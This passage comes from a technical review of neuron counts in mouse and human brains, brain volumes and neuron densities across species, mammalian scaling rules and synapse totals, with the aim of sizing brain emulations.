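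Valério-Gomes and colleagues noticed that their total was well below the 2006 figure and suggested that strain differences might explain the gap. The table makes that unlikely, because estimates also vary widely within each strain. Estimates for Swiss mice were about 70 million neurons in one study and 47.5 million in another, and those for C57BL/6 mice include both 69 million and 50.4 million. The highest count among the 19 Swiss mice in the 2015 study was 63.6 million.

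Age doesn't explain the gap either. Valério-Gomes and colleagues' mice were only a week or two younger than Fu and colleagues' 15-week-old mice, and both groups were male. The two averages differ by almost 19 million neurons, far more than one would expect from the variation among mice in either study. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, since the method's inventors worked on the studies with low counts as well as those with high ones. Most likely, the laboratories prepared or counted the suspensions differently, but it isn't clear which group's count was more accurate.

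Between 4 and 15 weeks, the neuron count in Fu and colleagues' mice rose from 57 to 69 million. Almost all of the increase was in the cerebellum, which went from 41 to 52 million neurons, and the olfactory bulb, which went from 5.4 to 7.2 million. The later fall to 63 million was not statistically significant.

Some of the apparent growth could have come from young neurons that already existed but did not yet carry enough NeuN to be counted. If so, the number of cells without NeuN should have fallen as the number with it rose. In the cerebellum it did not change significantly, so maturing neurons probably cannot account for an increase of 11 million. But Fu and colleagues found the increase surprising, and it rests on five mice at each age. It is also smaller than the differences between laboratories' counts for the adult cerebellum. Even if the increase is not real, their advice to use mice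 at least 11 weeks old as adults is sensible, because body and brain growth had largely levelled off by then.

### Where the neurons are

The laboratories' counts differ even more for individual regions than for the whole brain. The table gives the number of neurons in each region, in millions, and the region's share of the whole brain. For the 2015 study, the shares include the olfactory bulb.

| Region | Fu and colleagues, 15 weeks | Valério-Gomes and colleagues | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2015 |
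|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 52 (75%) | 32.0 (63%) | 30.7 (59%) |
| Olfactory bulb | 7.2 (10%) | 5.7 (11%) | 2.8 (5%) |
| Cortex and hippocampus | about 10 (14%), with the rest | 6.4 (13%) | 9.9 (19%) |
| Rest of the brain | counted above | 6.4 (13%) | 8.8 (17%) |

The cerebellum accounts for the whole gap between the first two columns. Fu and colleagues found 20 million more neurons there and about 3 million fewer outside the cerebellum and olfactory bulb. To explain the 20 million difference, the missing paraflocculus would have to contain more than a third of the cerebellum's neurons, which is implausible for such a small lobe.

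The results for the cortex differ about twofold. Fu and colleagues' figures imply only about 10 million neurons outside the cerebellum and olfactory bulb at 15 weeks. At 4 weeks, when that number was slightly larger, they found 15.7 million non-neuronal cells in the "rest of the brain", or 2.84 per neuron, which implies 5.5 million neurons there. Subtracting those leaves about 5 million for the cortex and hippocampus, compared with 9.9 million in the 2015 study. The dissections also differed, and the cortex and hippocampus weighed about 19 per cent more in the 2015 study than in Valério-Gomes and colleagues' mice, but that accounts for less than half of the difference between those two studies' counts.

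The regional figures in the 2015 study also do not quite match its total. Without the olfactory bulb, they add up to 49.3 million, but the study gives 47.5 million for the whole brain. Data were missing for some animals, so the averages probably come from slightly different sets of mice. The 4 per cent discrepancy is minor here, but shares calculated by dividing each region's figure by that total will not sum to 100 per cent.

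*Characterization of Neurophysiological and Behavioral Changes, MRI Brain Volumetry and 1H MRS*, a study of Huntington's disease in mice, provides an outside check on one region. Using stereology, it found about 2.6 million neurons in the striatum of healthy mice aged four and a half months. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Valério-Gomes and colleagues counted 3.0 million neurons in the basal ganglia and diencephalon together, which leaves only 0.4 million for the thalamus, the hypothalamus and everything else in those two regions. This seems too few, so either their count is low or the stereological one is high.

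Some of the numbers in atlases of cell density come from the same counts, so they don't independently confirm them. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a 2018 review, explains that the fractionator gives a total for each structure, which researchers then divide by a volume to get a density. If they take the volume from another source, its boundaries may not match those of the dissolved tissue. Multiplying such a density by a volume again only returns the original count, plus any error from mismatched boundaries.

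Using 50 million neurons instead of 70 million would lower the memory estimate for an emulation of the whole mouse brain by 29 per cent. It is harder to estimate the size of a model of the cortex alone, because the available counts range from about 5 to 10 million neurons.

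## How many neurons the human brain has

The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from a study of four men. A later study used the same method on five women and found an average of 67 billion. These were the only counts of whole human brains that Goriely found in 2024, and researchers disagree about whether they support any single number.

### From 100 billion to 86 billion

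For nearly two decades before the first of these counts, scientists usually gave the total as 100 billion. According to Goriely, published figures ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, and the field settled on 100 billion around 1991 with no clear study behind it. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Herculano-Houzel recalls beginning to doubt the figure while looking for the origin of the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. She asked prominent neuroscientists whose count it came from, but found no original source. Her colleague Roberto Lent had published a textbook in 2001 called *One hundred billion neurons*, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

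The figure was at least plausible. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, combined earlier stereological counts of the cortex and cerebellum and got 75 to 125 billion neurons, plus an unknown number in the rest of the brain. They then used the fractionator on the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had died without dementia, which took four to six weeks per brain.

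| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons, average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 82% | 16.3 ± 2.2 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 ± 6.7 billion |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | about 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain (average 1,509 g) | 100% | 86.1 ± 8.1 billion |

The figure for the rest of the brain is too low. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut it at different levels, and the NeuN stain misses some neurons in this region. But the error can't be very large, because even if every cell they classed as non-neuronal in the rest of the brain were a neuron, the whole brain's total would rise only to about 94 billion.

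The choice of brains is more of a concern. Azevedo and colleagues say they included the 71-year-old's brain because it had a similar number of cells to the others and slightly more neurons. Choosing a brain partly for its result can make a sample look more uniform than the population. If his brain had the highest count, 95.4 billion neurons, the other three averaged only 83 billion.

### The second count

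The five women, aged 71 to 84, were the healthy comparison group in *Cell number changes in Alzheimer’s disease relate to dementia* (Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2013). The researchers counted neurons in the left half of each brain and doubled the result, because the 2009 study had found no significant difference between the two sides. The average was 67.3 billion neurons. About 12.7 billion were in the cortex and white matter, and subtracting all the other regions from the total leaves about 54 billion in the cerebellum.

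The average was also low among the other nine women. The four who had signs of Alzheimer's in their brain tissue but no dementia averaged 63.2 billion neurons, and the five with dementia averaged 67.8 billion. The average for all 14 women was about 66 billion.

The women with dementia had 3.4 billion (29 per cent) fewer neurons in the cortex's grey matter than the healthy women, but their whole-brain total was no lower because variation elsewhere in the brain hid the loss. A whole-brain total is therefore a poor guide to the number of neurons in the cortex.

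### What nine brains can show

Goriely, a mathematician, accepts the counts for the sake of argument and asks what they reveal about people in general. For a sample of n brains with average m and standard deviation s, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the population's average is

m ± t × s / √n.

The multiplier t corrects for the poor estimate of the standard deviation that a small sample gives. For four brains it is 3.182, so the men's interval is 86.1 ± 13.0 billion, or about 73 to 99 billion. For five brains it is 2.776, and the women's interval is about 61 to 73 billion. The "± 8.1 billion" in the 2009 study measures how much the four brains differed, so anyone who reads it as the uncertainty of the average will be too confident.

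These intervals assume that neuron counts follow a normal distribution and that the brains were a fair sample. They also apply only to averages. For one more man drawn from the same population, the expected range is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n), or about 57 to 115 billion. This range is more relevant to an emulation, which would copy one person's brain.

The nine brains average about 76 billion neurons. Pooling them gives an interval of about 67 to 85 billion, which excludes 86 billion, but they do not look like a single sample. The highest count among the women was 72.1 billion, and the lowest among the men was 78.8 billion. If both groups came from populations with the same average, a gap this large would arise only about 1 per cent of the time. The pooled average therefore depends heavily on how many brains came from each study, and the pooled interval has little meaning until someone explains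 the gap.

### Why the two studies differ

Herculano-Houzel and others suggested in 2015 that biological variation could account for differences of 25 per cent or more in small human samples. Goriely objects that such variation should also have appeared within each study, where the standard deviations were only 9 and 7 per cent of the averages.

Differences in age and sex between the groups probably explain little of the 19-billion-neuron gap between the 2009 and 2013 studies. About 15 billion of that gap is in the cerebellum. In *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues (2016) counted cells in 31 cerebella from people aged 25 to 92. They found no difference between men and women and no loss of neurons with age. A gap as large as the one between the two earlier studies would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

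Studies disagree on whether men and women have different numbers of neurons in the cortex. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used the fractionator on 43 brains and found that neither age nor sex affected the number of neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, used stereology on 94 Danish brains and found an average of 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men. A difference of 4 billion could account for the gap in the cortex, but not for the much larger gap in the cerebellum.

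Brain size is a better explanation. The women's brains averaged 1,291 g, compared with 1,509 g for the men's. Scaling the women's neuron count up in proportion gives 78.6 billion, which Goriely acknowledges would bring the studies much closer. He is reluctant to accept this explanation because the heavier brains among the five women did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 g, had 72.0 billion, almost the highest count. But five brains are too few to rule out that heavier brains tend to have more neurons.

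The published figures support the size explanation more strongly than Goriely suggests. Both studies found about 113 million cells per gram of brain, counting neurons and other cells together. Andrade-Moraes and colleagues report that the cerebellum made up 8.1 to 9.1 per cent of brain mass, or about 105 to 117 g in the healthy women. The men's cerebella averaged 154 g, so the women's were 24 to 32 per cent lighter, and they had about 22 per cent fewer neurons. Size explains only part of the gap in the cortex, which weighed 14 per cent less in the women but had about a fifth fewer neurons.

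Differences in laboratory practice could explain some of the remainder. The two studies shared a brain bank and several researchers, including Lent, but the 2009 team pumped fixative through the arteries, while the 2013 team soaked the tissue in it, later froze the samples and ground them with a machine. Azevedo and colleagues warn that the NeuN stain works only if fixation is short, so changes in preparation could alter the share of cells counted as neurons. The matching number of cells per gram makes it less likely that many more nuclei were lost in one study than in the other, though some could have been lost in both.

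### The replies to Goriely

Lent, the senior author of the 2013 study, had given Goriely its data. He then defended the established figure in a letter, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025), to the journal *Brain*, which had published Goriely's article. In the abstract, Lent credits the fractionator with replacing an unsupported 100 billion with a measured figure about 15 per cent lower, and with showing that glia are about as numerous as neurons. He answers the criticism of small samples by saying that human brains are difficult to work with after death, and stresses the need for stains that mark all neurons and nothing else. He also argues that good cell counts would help researchers study development and disease and perhaps predict cell numbers in living people. He ends the abstract by recommending caution in using neuron counts.

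The practical difficulties explain why the samples are small, but they don't make the average any more certain. The upper end of Goriely's interval for men, 99 billion, is almost the old figure of 100 billion, so the 2009 study barely rules out the number it replaced. Lent's title is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 result from Lent's own laboratory. But Goriely's conclusion that "No, we don't" know the number could mislead too, because the two studies roughly agree on the total and differ by only about 9 per cent after adjusting for brain mass.

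Christopher von Bartheld, a neuroscientist who has worked with Herculano-Houzel on the history of cell counting, also replied in 2025. According to a summary in the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but considered rough estimates and ranges justified.

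The post also says that some of the women were born during or shortly after the Second World War, and that wartime malnutrition may have reduced their neuron counts. Their ages at death make this a weak explanation. All of them had died by 2013, so none was born after 1942, and at most three could have been born during the war.

Counts from 2026 cover only individual brain regions, so they cannot establish how many neurons the whole brain has. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports direct counts from three-dimensional microscope images, and *Microstructural alterations of human medial temporal lobe in dementia* uses the fractionator on a region involved in memory.

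### The cortex and the cerebellum

Counts of the cortex cover many more brains, but their averages differ by a factor of two. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four studies, including Haug's stereological study of 111 brains. The table adds the healthy women from the 2013 study.

| Study | Method | Brains | Average, billions | Range between people, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
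| Haug | stereology | 111 | 16.5 | 10–25 |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen | stereology | 94 | 21 | 14.7–32 |
| Azevedo and colleagues | fractionator | 4 | 16.3 | not given |
| Andrade-Moraes and colleagues | fractionator | 5 | 12.7 | not given |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | fractionator | 43 | 10.2 | 7.2–14.4 |

The highest count among Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' 43 brains is below the lowest among Pakkenberg and Gundersen's 94. Differences in which parts of the brain the studies counted explain only a little of this gap. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the medial temporal lobe, where Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues found 525 million neurons in men and 347 million in women. They also appear to have left out the white matter, which had about 0.9 billion neurons in the healthy women in the 2013 study. Adding both would raise their average to about 11.5 billion, still little more than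 half of Pakkenberg and Gundersen's figure.

It would also remain about 30 per cent below the 2009 average, even though both studies used tissue from the same brain bank. The larger sample suggests that either the four men had unusually many cortical neurons or the laboratory's results changed with its procedure.

Stereologists have partly endorsed Azevedo and colleagues' 2009 result. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* finds that their numbers outside the cerebellum are within the normal range, and accepts the fractionator as a reliable way to get totals if the stain identifies cells correctly. That supports an average of about 16 billion cortical neurons, but not necessarily the later average of 10 billion. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues note that no type of neuron in the adult cortex is known to lack NeuN, so missing cell types are unlikely to explain the lower average, though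 weak staining or lost nuclei could.

In all three of the larger studies, the person with the most cortical neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of that spread must be measurement error, but brains also differ greatly. Pittella cites a series of 1,130 adults whose brains weighed from 900 to 1,720 g.

Azevedo and colleagues cite two earlier stereological averages for the cerebellum, 70 billion and 101 billion neurons. The 2013 figure is about 54 billion. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 47 billion neurons, more than twice the highest average for the whole cortex. Most of the uncertainty in the human total therefore comes from the cerebellum, whose neurons are mostly very small.

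### Which total to use

For an average adult, 75 to 80 billion neurons is a better estimate than 86 billion. Averaging the figures for men and women equally gives 77 billion. Pittella puts the average adult brain at 1,400 g. A brain of that weight would have 73 billion neurons at the density from the 2013 study and 80 billion at the density from the 2009 study.

A working figure of 86 billion is still reasonable, because most published estimates use it and it would be only about 12 per cent too high if the true average is 77 billion. It should come with a range of 60 to 100 billion, which covers all nine healthy brains and both of Goriely's intervals. Allowing for the highest stereological counts would extend the range to about 125 billion. Scientific American wrongly treats a disputed average as a minimum when it describes the human brain as having "upward of 86 billion neurons".

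An estimate for a smaller brain should use a smaller neuron count. The figure of 86 billion neurons came from brains that averaged 1,509 g, so combining it with the volume of a much smaller brain would give a higher neuron density than anyone has measured.

For a model of the cortex alone, 16 billion neurons is a sensible middle value for the average person, with a range of 10 to 21 billion. A particular person could fall well outside that range, and the planner could learn the actual number only by counting the neurons in that person's brain.

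## Brain volume, neuron density and how they scale

A brain's neuron density is the number of neurons it has per cubic millimetre. On the usual figures, a fly brain has almost 50 times the neuron density of a human brain, so scaling up from a small brain to a large one requires a rule for how density changes. Biologists have worked out such rules for mammals, but the rules differ between groups of animals and work better for some parts of the brain than for the whole.

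### Measuring volume

Researchers usually measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or from slices of the brain. An MRI scanner divides the head into voxels, and software or a trained person marks those that contain brain. The volume is the number of marked voxels multiplied by the volume of each. With slices, a technician measures the area of brain in each slice, or in every tenth one, adds up the areas and multiplies by the distance between the measured slices.

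MRI works in living animals, so the tissue has its natural size, but voxels at the brain's edge contain both brain and other material. This matters most in small brains. A sphere of 440 mm³, about the volume of a mouse brain, grows by 6 per cent if its edge moves outwards by 0.1 mm.

Slices have a sharper edge, but preparing them changes the tissue. A brain usually shrinks when it is preserved, dehydrated with alcohol and embedded in wax or resin. If it loses 10 per cent of its length, width and height, it loses 27 per cent of its volume, and its apparent neuron density rises by 37 per cent. The knife can also squash each slice. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the volume of the largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution, about 1.05 mm³ of cortex, is corrected for this squashing.

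Some measurements also include fluid. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives an average brain volume of 1,350 cm³ and a skull cavity of 1,700 cm³. It attributes the difference to about 200 cm³ of blood and up to 150 cm³ of cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid around the brain and in its hollow spaces. Using the cavity's volume as the brain's would overstate the amount of tissue by 26 per cent.

The same source gives an average brain weight of 1,400 g, which works out to a density of 1.04 g/cm³. The four men who averaged 86 billion neurons had brains that averaged 1,509 g, or about 1,455 cm³ at that density. That is above the range of 1,000 to 1,400 cm³ that Zanichelli and colleagues give for adults, and 21 per cent more than the 1,200 cm³ they pair with 86 billion neurons.

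For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues give 420 to 460 mm³ when they describe the animal and about 500 mm³ when they estimate data storage. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* also gives 420 mm³, but both sources cite the same measurement, by Vincent and colleagues, so their agreement does not confirm the figure. The latter paper also says that a mouse brain weighs about 0.5 g, which would be about 480 mm³. Any value from 420 to 500 mm³ is defensible.

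The fly brain's volume of 0.04 mm³ is about three quarters of 0.054 mm³, the volume of a male's brain and nerve cord together. Larger figures for the brain may be the volume of the box that a microscope scanned. Zanichelli and colleagues list one recording from a box of 665 by 333 by 245 micrometres, which also comes to 0.054 mm³, though it included the brain without the nerve cord. They estimate that another recording covered about 90 per cent of the fly's brain, which is the box's 0.036 mm³ divided by the brain's 0.04 mm³. Some of that box was presumably empty, in which case the true coverage was lower.

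The zebrafish figure of 0.08 mm³ is also the volume of a box around the brain. An ellipsoid that just fits inside a box fills π/6 of it, or 52 per cent, which here would be 0.042 mm³. A fish brain isn't an ellipsoid, but its true volume is probably closer to 0.042 mm³ than to 0.08 mm³. Larger figures are also in use. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one reconstructed piece of 0.0024 mm³ as 2.4 per cent of the brain, which implies a total of 0.1 mm³, and the image dimensions they give for the ZAPBench recording multiply to 0.11 mm³.

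### Neurons per cubic millimetre

The densities below use the standard neuron counts and volumes, including 440 mm³ for the mouse brain. The last column shows how much the density changes with other published or calculated inputs.

| Brain | Neurons per mm³ | Brain volume per neuron | Density with other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 3.5 million | 290 µm³ | 3.0–3.5 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 1.25 million | 800 µm³ | 1.25–3.3 million |
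| Mouse | 160,000 | 6,300 µm³ | 100,000–180,000 |
| Human | 72,000 | 14,000 µm³ | 54,000–72,000 |

The fish has the widest range of density estimates. If it has 140,000 neurons, as the newest draft map suggests, and a brain of 0.042 mm³, its density is 3.3 million neurons per mm³, almost the same as the fly's. The apparent difference in density between the two animals could come entirely from the box and the older neuron count.

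A neuron density is meaningful only if the count and the volume cover the same tissue. Dividing the fly brain's 140,000 neurons by 0.054 mm³, a volume that includes the nerve cord, gives 2.6 million per mm³, about a quarter too low for the brain alone. Dividing the male fly's full count of 166,691 neurons by the same volume gives 3.1 million per mm³, a fair figure for the brain and cord together.

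The usual human density of 72,000 neurons per mm³ has a similar fault, since its count and volume come from brains of different sizes. Using each group's average brain mass gives 59,000 for the four men and 54,000 for the five healthy women. The lightest of the women's brains had about 74,000, so 72,000 is possible for an individual but too high for an average.

### Why larger brains are less dense

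Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, reviewed fractionator counts for 41 mammal species and concluded that neuron density falls because neurons get larger. They define a neuron's size as that of the whole cell, including its axon and dendrites. They compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches. The larger the peaches, the fewer fit in the bowl, so counting the stones gives their average size.

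This reasoning works only if non-neuronal cells take up a steady share of the space, and they seem to. Across the 41 species, the mass of a brain structure rose almost exactly in proportion to its number of non-neuronal cells. The review also cites a model in which the average mass of a neuron is about 0.65 divided by the neuron density, which implies that neurons make up roughly 65 per cent of the tissue whatever their size.

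Neurons are therefore farther apart because they are larger, not because glia crowd them out. Glia fill the expanded tissue at a nearly constant density, so there are more glia for each neuron. If an emulation also needed glia, their number would follow brain volume more closely than neuron count.

One likely reason for the larger neurons is that an axon has to be longer to cross a larger brain. In mammals, many long axons run through white matter, which contains very few neurons. An elephant's cortex has 1,382 g of white matter, almost as much as its 1,432 g of grey matter, where most of the cortical neurons are.

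Neuron density also falls within the grey matter, so white matter cannot be the whole explanation. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that a tenfold increase in cortical neurons across rodents goes with a 39-fold increase in grey matter volume, which cuts density by about three quarters. Across primates, the same increase in neurons goes with only about an eightfold increase in volume, and the data are consistent with no change in density.

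### Exponents from pairs of brains

Biologists usually describe the relationship between volume V and neuron number N with a power law:

V = a × N^b

Here a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. If b is 1, volume grows in proportion to neuron number and density stays the same. If b is greater than 1, volume grows faster and density falls. Two brains are enough to calculate b:

b = log(V₂ / V₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

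A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 11,000 times the volume, so b = log 11,000 / log 500 ≈ 1.50. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,730 times the volume, so b ≈ 1.11.

Neither exponent can safely be extended to a third brain. Extending the fly-to-mouse line to 86 billion neurons gives a human brain of almost 19 litres, about 15 times the real volume. Using the same line to estimate neurons from volume gives only 14 billion for a 1,200 cm³ brain. Extending the mouse-to-human line down to 140,000 neurons gives a fly brain of 0.44 mm³, which is 11 times too large.

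The fly and the fish give an even worse exponent, about −2, because by the standard figures the fish has fewer neurons in a larger brain. A negative exponent would mean that brains shrink as they gain neurons.

Two points always fit a line exactly, so an exponent calculated from one pair comes with no estimate of its error. Varying the inputs gives some idea of the error's size. The exponent is 1.0 if the mouse has 50 million neurons in 500 mm³ and the human has 100 billion in 1,000 cm³. It is 1.2 if the mouse has 70 million in 420 mm³ and the human has 60 billion in 1,400 cm³. Over a 1,230-fold increase in neurons, adding 0.1 to the exponent doubles the predicted volume.

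### Rodents, primates and other mammals

A better method is to plot many related species on logarithmic axes and fit a line, whose slope is the exponent. Herculano-Houzel's group has done this with fractionator counts, mostly using brain mass, which is nearly proportional to volume. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that brain mass rises much faster than neuron number in rodents, but roughly in proportion to it in primates. By these scaling rules, a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kg, and a primate brain with the same number about 1.45 kg.

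Later exponents for the whole brain are below. The first three come from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, a group that includes elephants, elephant shrews and golden moles. The last two come from the 2025 paper *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

| Group | Exponent and standard error | Increase in mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits | 1.499 ± 0.107 | 32-fold |
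| Afrotherians | 1.451 ± 0.163 | 28-fold |
| Insectivores | 1.016 ± 0.108 | 10-fold |
| Non-primates together | 1.291 ± 0.041 | 20-fold |
| Primates | 1.130 ± 0.036 | 13-fold |

The newer figures make the contrast between primates and other mammals less dramatic. The 2025 formulas, with mass M in grams, are:

Non-primates: M = e^−23.795 × N^1.291

Primates: M = e^−21.061 × N^1.130

For 100 billion neurons, the non-primate formula gives a brain mass of 7.4 kg and the primate formula gives 1.9 kg. The paper's worked prediction for the whale does not quite match its printed non-primate formula, and scaling up from that prediction gives about 9 kg instead of 7.4 kg. The non-primate brain is therefore about four or five times as heavy as the primate one, compared with 31 times in the 2009 version.

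The 45 kg figure is a long extrapolation. The largest living rodent, the capybara, has a brain of about 80 g, so the imaginary brain is more than 500 times as heavy as any living rodent's. The pooled formula includes much larger brains, but it appears to include the elephant's, whose unusually large number of neurons would lower the exponent. The formula may therefore understate how fast brain mass rises with neuron count in more typical non-primates.

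At brain sizes that both primates and non-primates reach, the difference is smaller but still matters. A rhesus monkey's brain also weighs about 80 g, and for that mass the 2025 formulas give 6.0 billion neurons in a primate and 3.0 billion in a non-primate.

The exponent of 1.11 from mouse to human is close to the primate exponent of 1.13, but partly by coincidence, because the calculation compares a rodent with a primate and the two groups follow different scaling rules. An exponent of 1.13 is reasonable for scaling a result from a monkey to a human, while 1.5 is better for scaling from a mouse to a larger rodent. The mammalian rules don't extend to insects. For a brain with the fly's 140,000 neurons, the non-primate formula gives about 0.2 mm³, five times the real volume.

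### The elephant

Before anyone had counted the neurons in an elephant's brain, Herculano-Houzel used the rodent rule to predict a total of 23 billion (BioNumbers, *Predicted number of neurons in elephant brains*). In 2014, she and her colleagues counted 257 billion in one African elephant, 11 times as many. The 2025 non-primate formula also falls well short, with about 70 billion. Although elephants are not primates, the primate formula comes closest, with about 217 billion.

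The elephant's cerebellum accounts for the failure. It held 251 billion neurons, 97.5 per cent of the brain's total, in a quarter of the brain's mass. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. The table compares the elephant with the minke whale and with the average of the four men.

| | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
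| Brain mass | 1,509 g | 4,619 g | 2,684 g |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion | 57 billion |
| Share in the cerebellum | 80% | 97.5% | 94% |
| Neurons per mg, whole brain | 57,000 | 56,000 | 21,000 |
| Neurons per mg, cortex | 13,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Neurons per mg, cerebellum | 448,000 | 214,000 | 130,000 |

Elephant and human brains have almost the same overall neuron density, and the elephant's brain is three times as large. But the elephant's cortex has less than a sixth of the human cortex's density and only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. A larger share of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where neurons are packed most tightly, and this makes up for the low density elsewhere.

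Leaving the cerebellum out of an elephant brain emulation would remove 97.5 per cent of the neurons from the model but only about 25 per cent of the tissue to scan. In a human brain emulation, it would remove about 80 per cent of the neurons and 10 per cent of the tissue. Multiplying either brain's average neuron density by the volume of the remaining tissue would therefore greatly overestimate the number of neurons left to model.

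Separate scaling rules for each brain region estimate neuron counts better than one rule for the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the elephant's cortex had about as many neurons as expected for an afrotherian cortex of its mass. The minke whale is a cleaner test because the researchers left it out when they fitted their formulas. For a cortex of its mass, the non-primate rule gives 3.4 billion neurons, close to the 3.2 billion they counted. The whole-brain rule gives 38.7 billion, but they counted 57.5 billion, which is 49 per cent more.

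### How far to trust the rules

Many of these fits are based on few species and few animals. The elephant and whale figures each come from one individual, and the whale's was obtained by doubling the figure for half a brain. The 2014 review covered 15 primate species and 10 species of rodents and rabbits, but only five afrotherian species. With five species, the standard error in the table corresponds to a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.0 for the afrotherian exponent, which includes almost every value proposed for mammals.

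The estimates are more precise for the groups with more species. Similar calculations give intervals of about 1.25 to 1.75 for rodents and rabbits and, assuming 15 species, 1.05 to 1.21 for primates. The intervals do not overlap, though the gap is narrow. The primate interval also excludes 1, so primate scaling is only approximately "proportional". Using only one or two animals per species reduces reliability less than using few species, because individuals typically differ by tens of per cent while the species differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

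The intervals are probably too narrow, however, because related species are not independent data points. Two closely related monkeys may have similar brains because they inherited them from a recent common ancestor, so counting both as separate evidence overstates the sample size. Biologists can correct for this by fitting the differences between branches of the family tree, but the 2025 formulas come from ordinary regressions without this correction.

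Shared ancestry is unlikely to explain why rodents and primates follow different rules. In the 2014 review, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the cortex follows the same rule in rodents and afrotherians, whose ancestors separated over 100 million years ago. Primates separated from rodents later, about 90 million years ago, but follow a different rule. If similarity depended only on how closely groups are related, rodents would be more like primates than like afrotherians. The primate pattern may still have arisen only once, in which case all 15 primates reflect a single evolutionary change. That would be a problem for a general theory of brain evolution but not for an estimate of the human brain, since humans are primates.

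Goriely raises a more basic objection, that the neuron counts themselves are too weak. He criticizes scaling laws that relate neuron number to body weight, which he says add to a "scientific tower built on sand", but laws based on brain mass use the same counts. He notes that the figures for other species "suffer from the same sampling problem", though he allows that comparisons between species may still be valid if the same bias affects all of them.

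The mathematics supports that concession. If the fractionator misses 20 per cent of neurons in every species, every point on the logarithmic plot shifts by the same distance and the slope does not change. A bias that grows with brain size would change the slope only slightly. If neuron numbers span a thousandfold range, and the fractionator misses 30 per cent of neurons in the largest brains and none in the smallest, the exponent would be too high by about 0.05. The dispute over the human total matters more for densities, which change by the same percentage as the count.

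Stereology is a harder test, with mixed results. In the elephant, an earlier microscope study by Haug found about 5,000 cortical neurons per mm³, roughly 30 per cent more than the fractionator. In the minke whale, stereology gave 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times as many as the fractionator. The whale researchers suspect that the stereological studies sampled too little tissue. They may be right, but their argument partly assumes that the whale fits the rule, which is the point in dispute. Microscope estimates of neuron density in the human cortex have also varied widely, with two from the early 1950s giving 8,750 and 48,100 neurons per mm³.

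Electron microscopy provides a check independent of both methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and about 16,000 identified cells, apparently the neurons, in 1.05 mm³ of human temporal cortex. Density was about eight times lower in the human sample. Fractionator counts for cortical grey matter differ by a factor of about six, from up to 122,000 per milligram in the mouse to 21,000 in the human. The electron microscopy figures come from single samples of different cortical areas, so the two ratios should not be expected to agree closely, but they make it very unlikely that the fall in density is an artefact of the fractionator.

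None of these rules applies to individuals of the same species. In their 2015 study of mice, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that animals with more neurons had smaller cells on average, so larger brains did not have more neurons. The few human counts give conflicting evidence on whether the same is true of people. An MRI scan can measure how much tissue someone would have to image to emulate a particular person, but it cannot yet give a reliable estimate of how many neurons the model would need.

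## From neurons to synapses

A simple model of a neuron stores only a few numbers for the cell itself, but each of its synapses adds a strength and a target. When the neuron spikes, the program must pass the signal on at every outgoing synapse. A neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses that spikes five times a second therefore causes 25,000 synaptic updates a second. In a model of a mammal's brain, synapses nearly always take up most of the memory and often most of the computation. The main exception is a model with very detailed neurons, whose equations can require more computation than their synapses.

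### Two ways to estimate the total

Researchers can multiply the number of neurons N by the average number of synapses per neuron s, or multiply the volume of tissue V by the density of synapses d:

S = N × s or S = V × d

The two agree only if all four values describe the same tissue, in which case s equals d multiplied by the volume per neuron. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* (Staffler, Berning and colleagues, 2017) gives a density of about 1 synapse per cubic micrometre in mammalian cortex. A mouse brain has about 6,300 µm³ of tissue per neuron, so if the whole brain had that density, it would have about 6,300 synapses per neuron.

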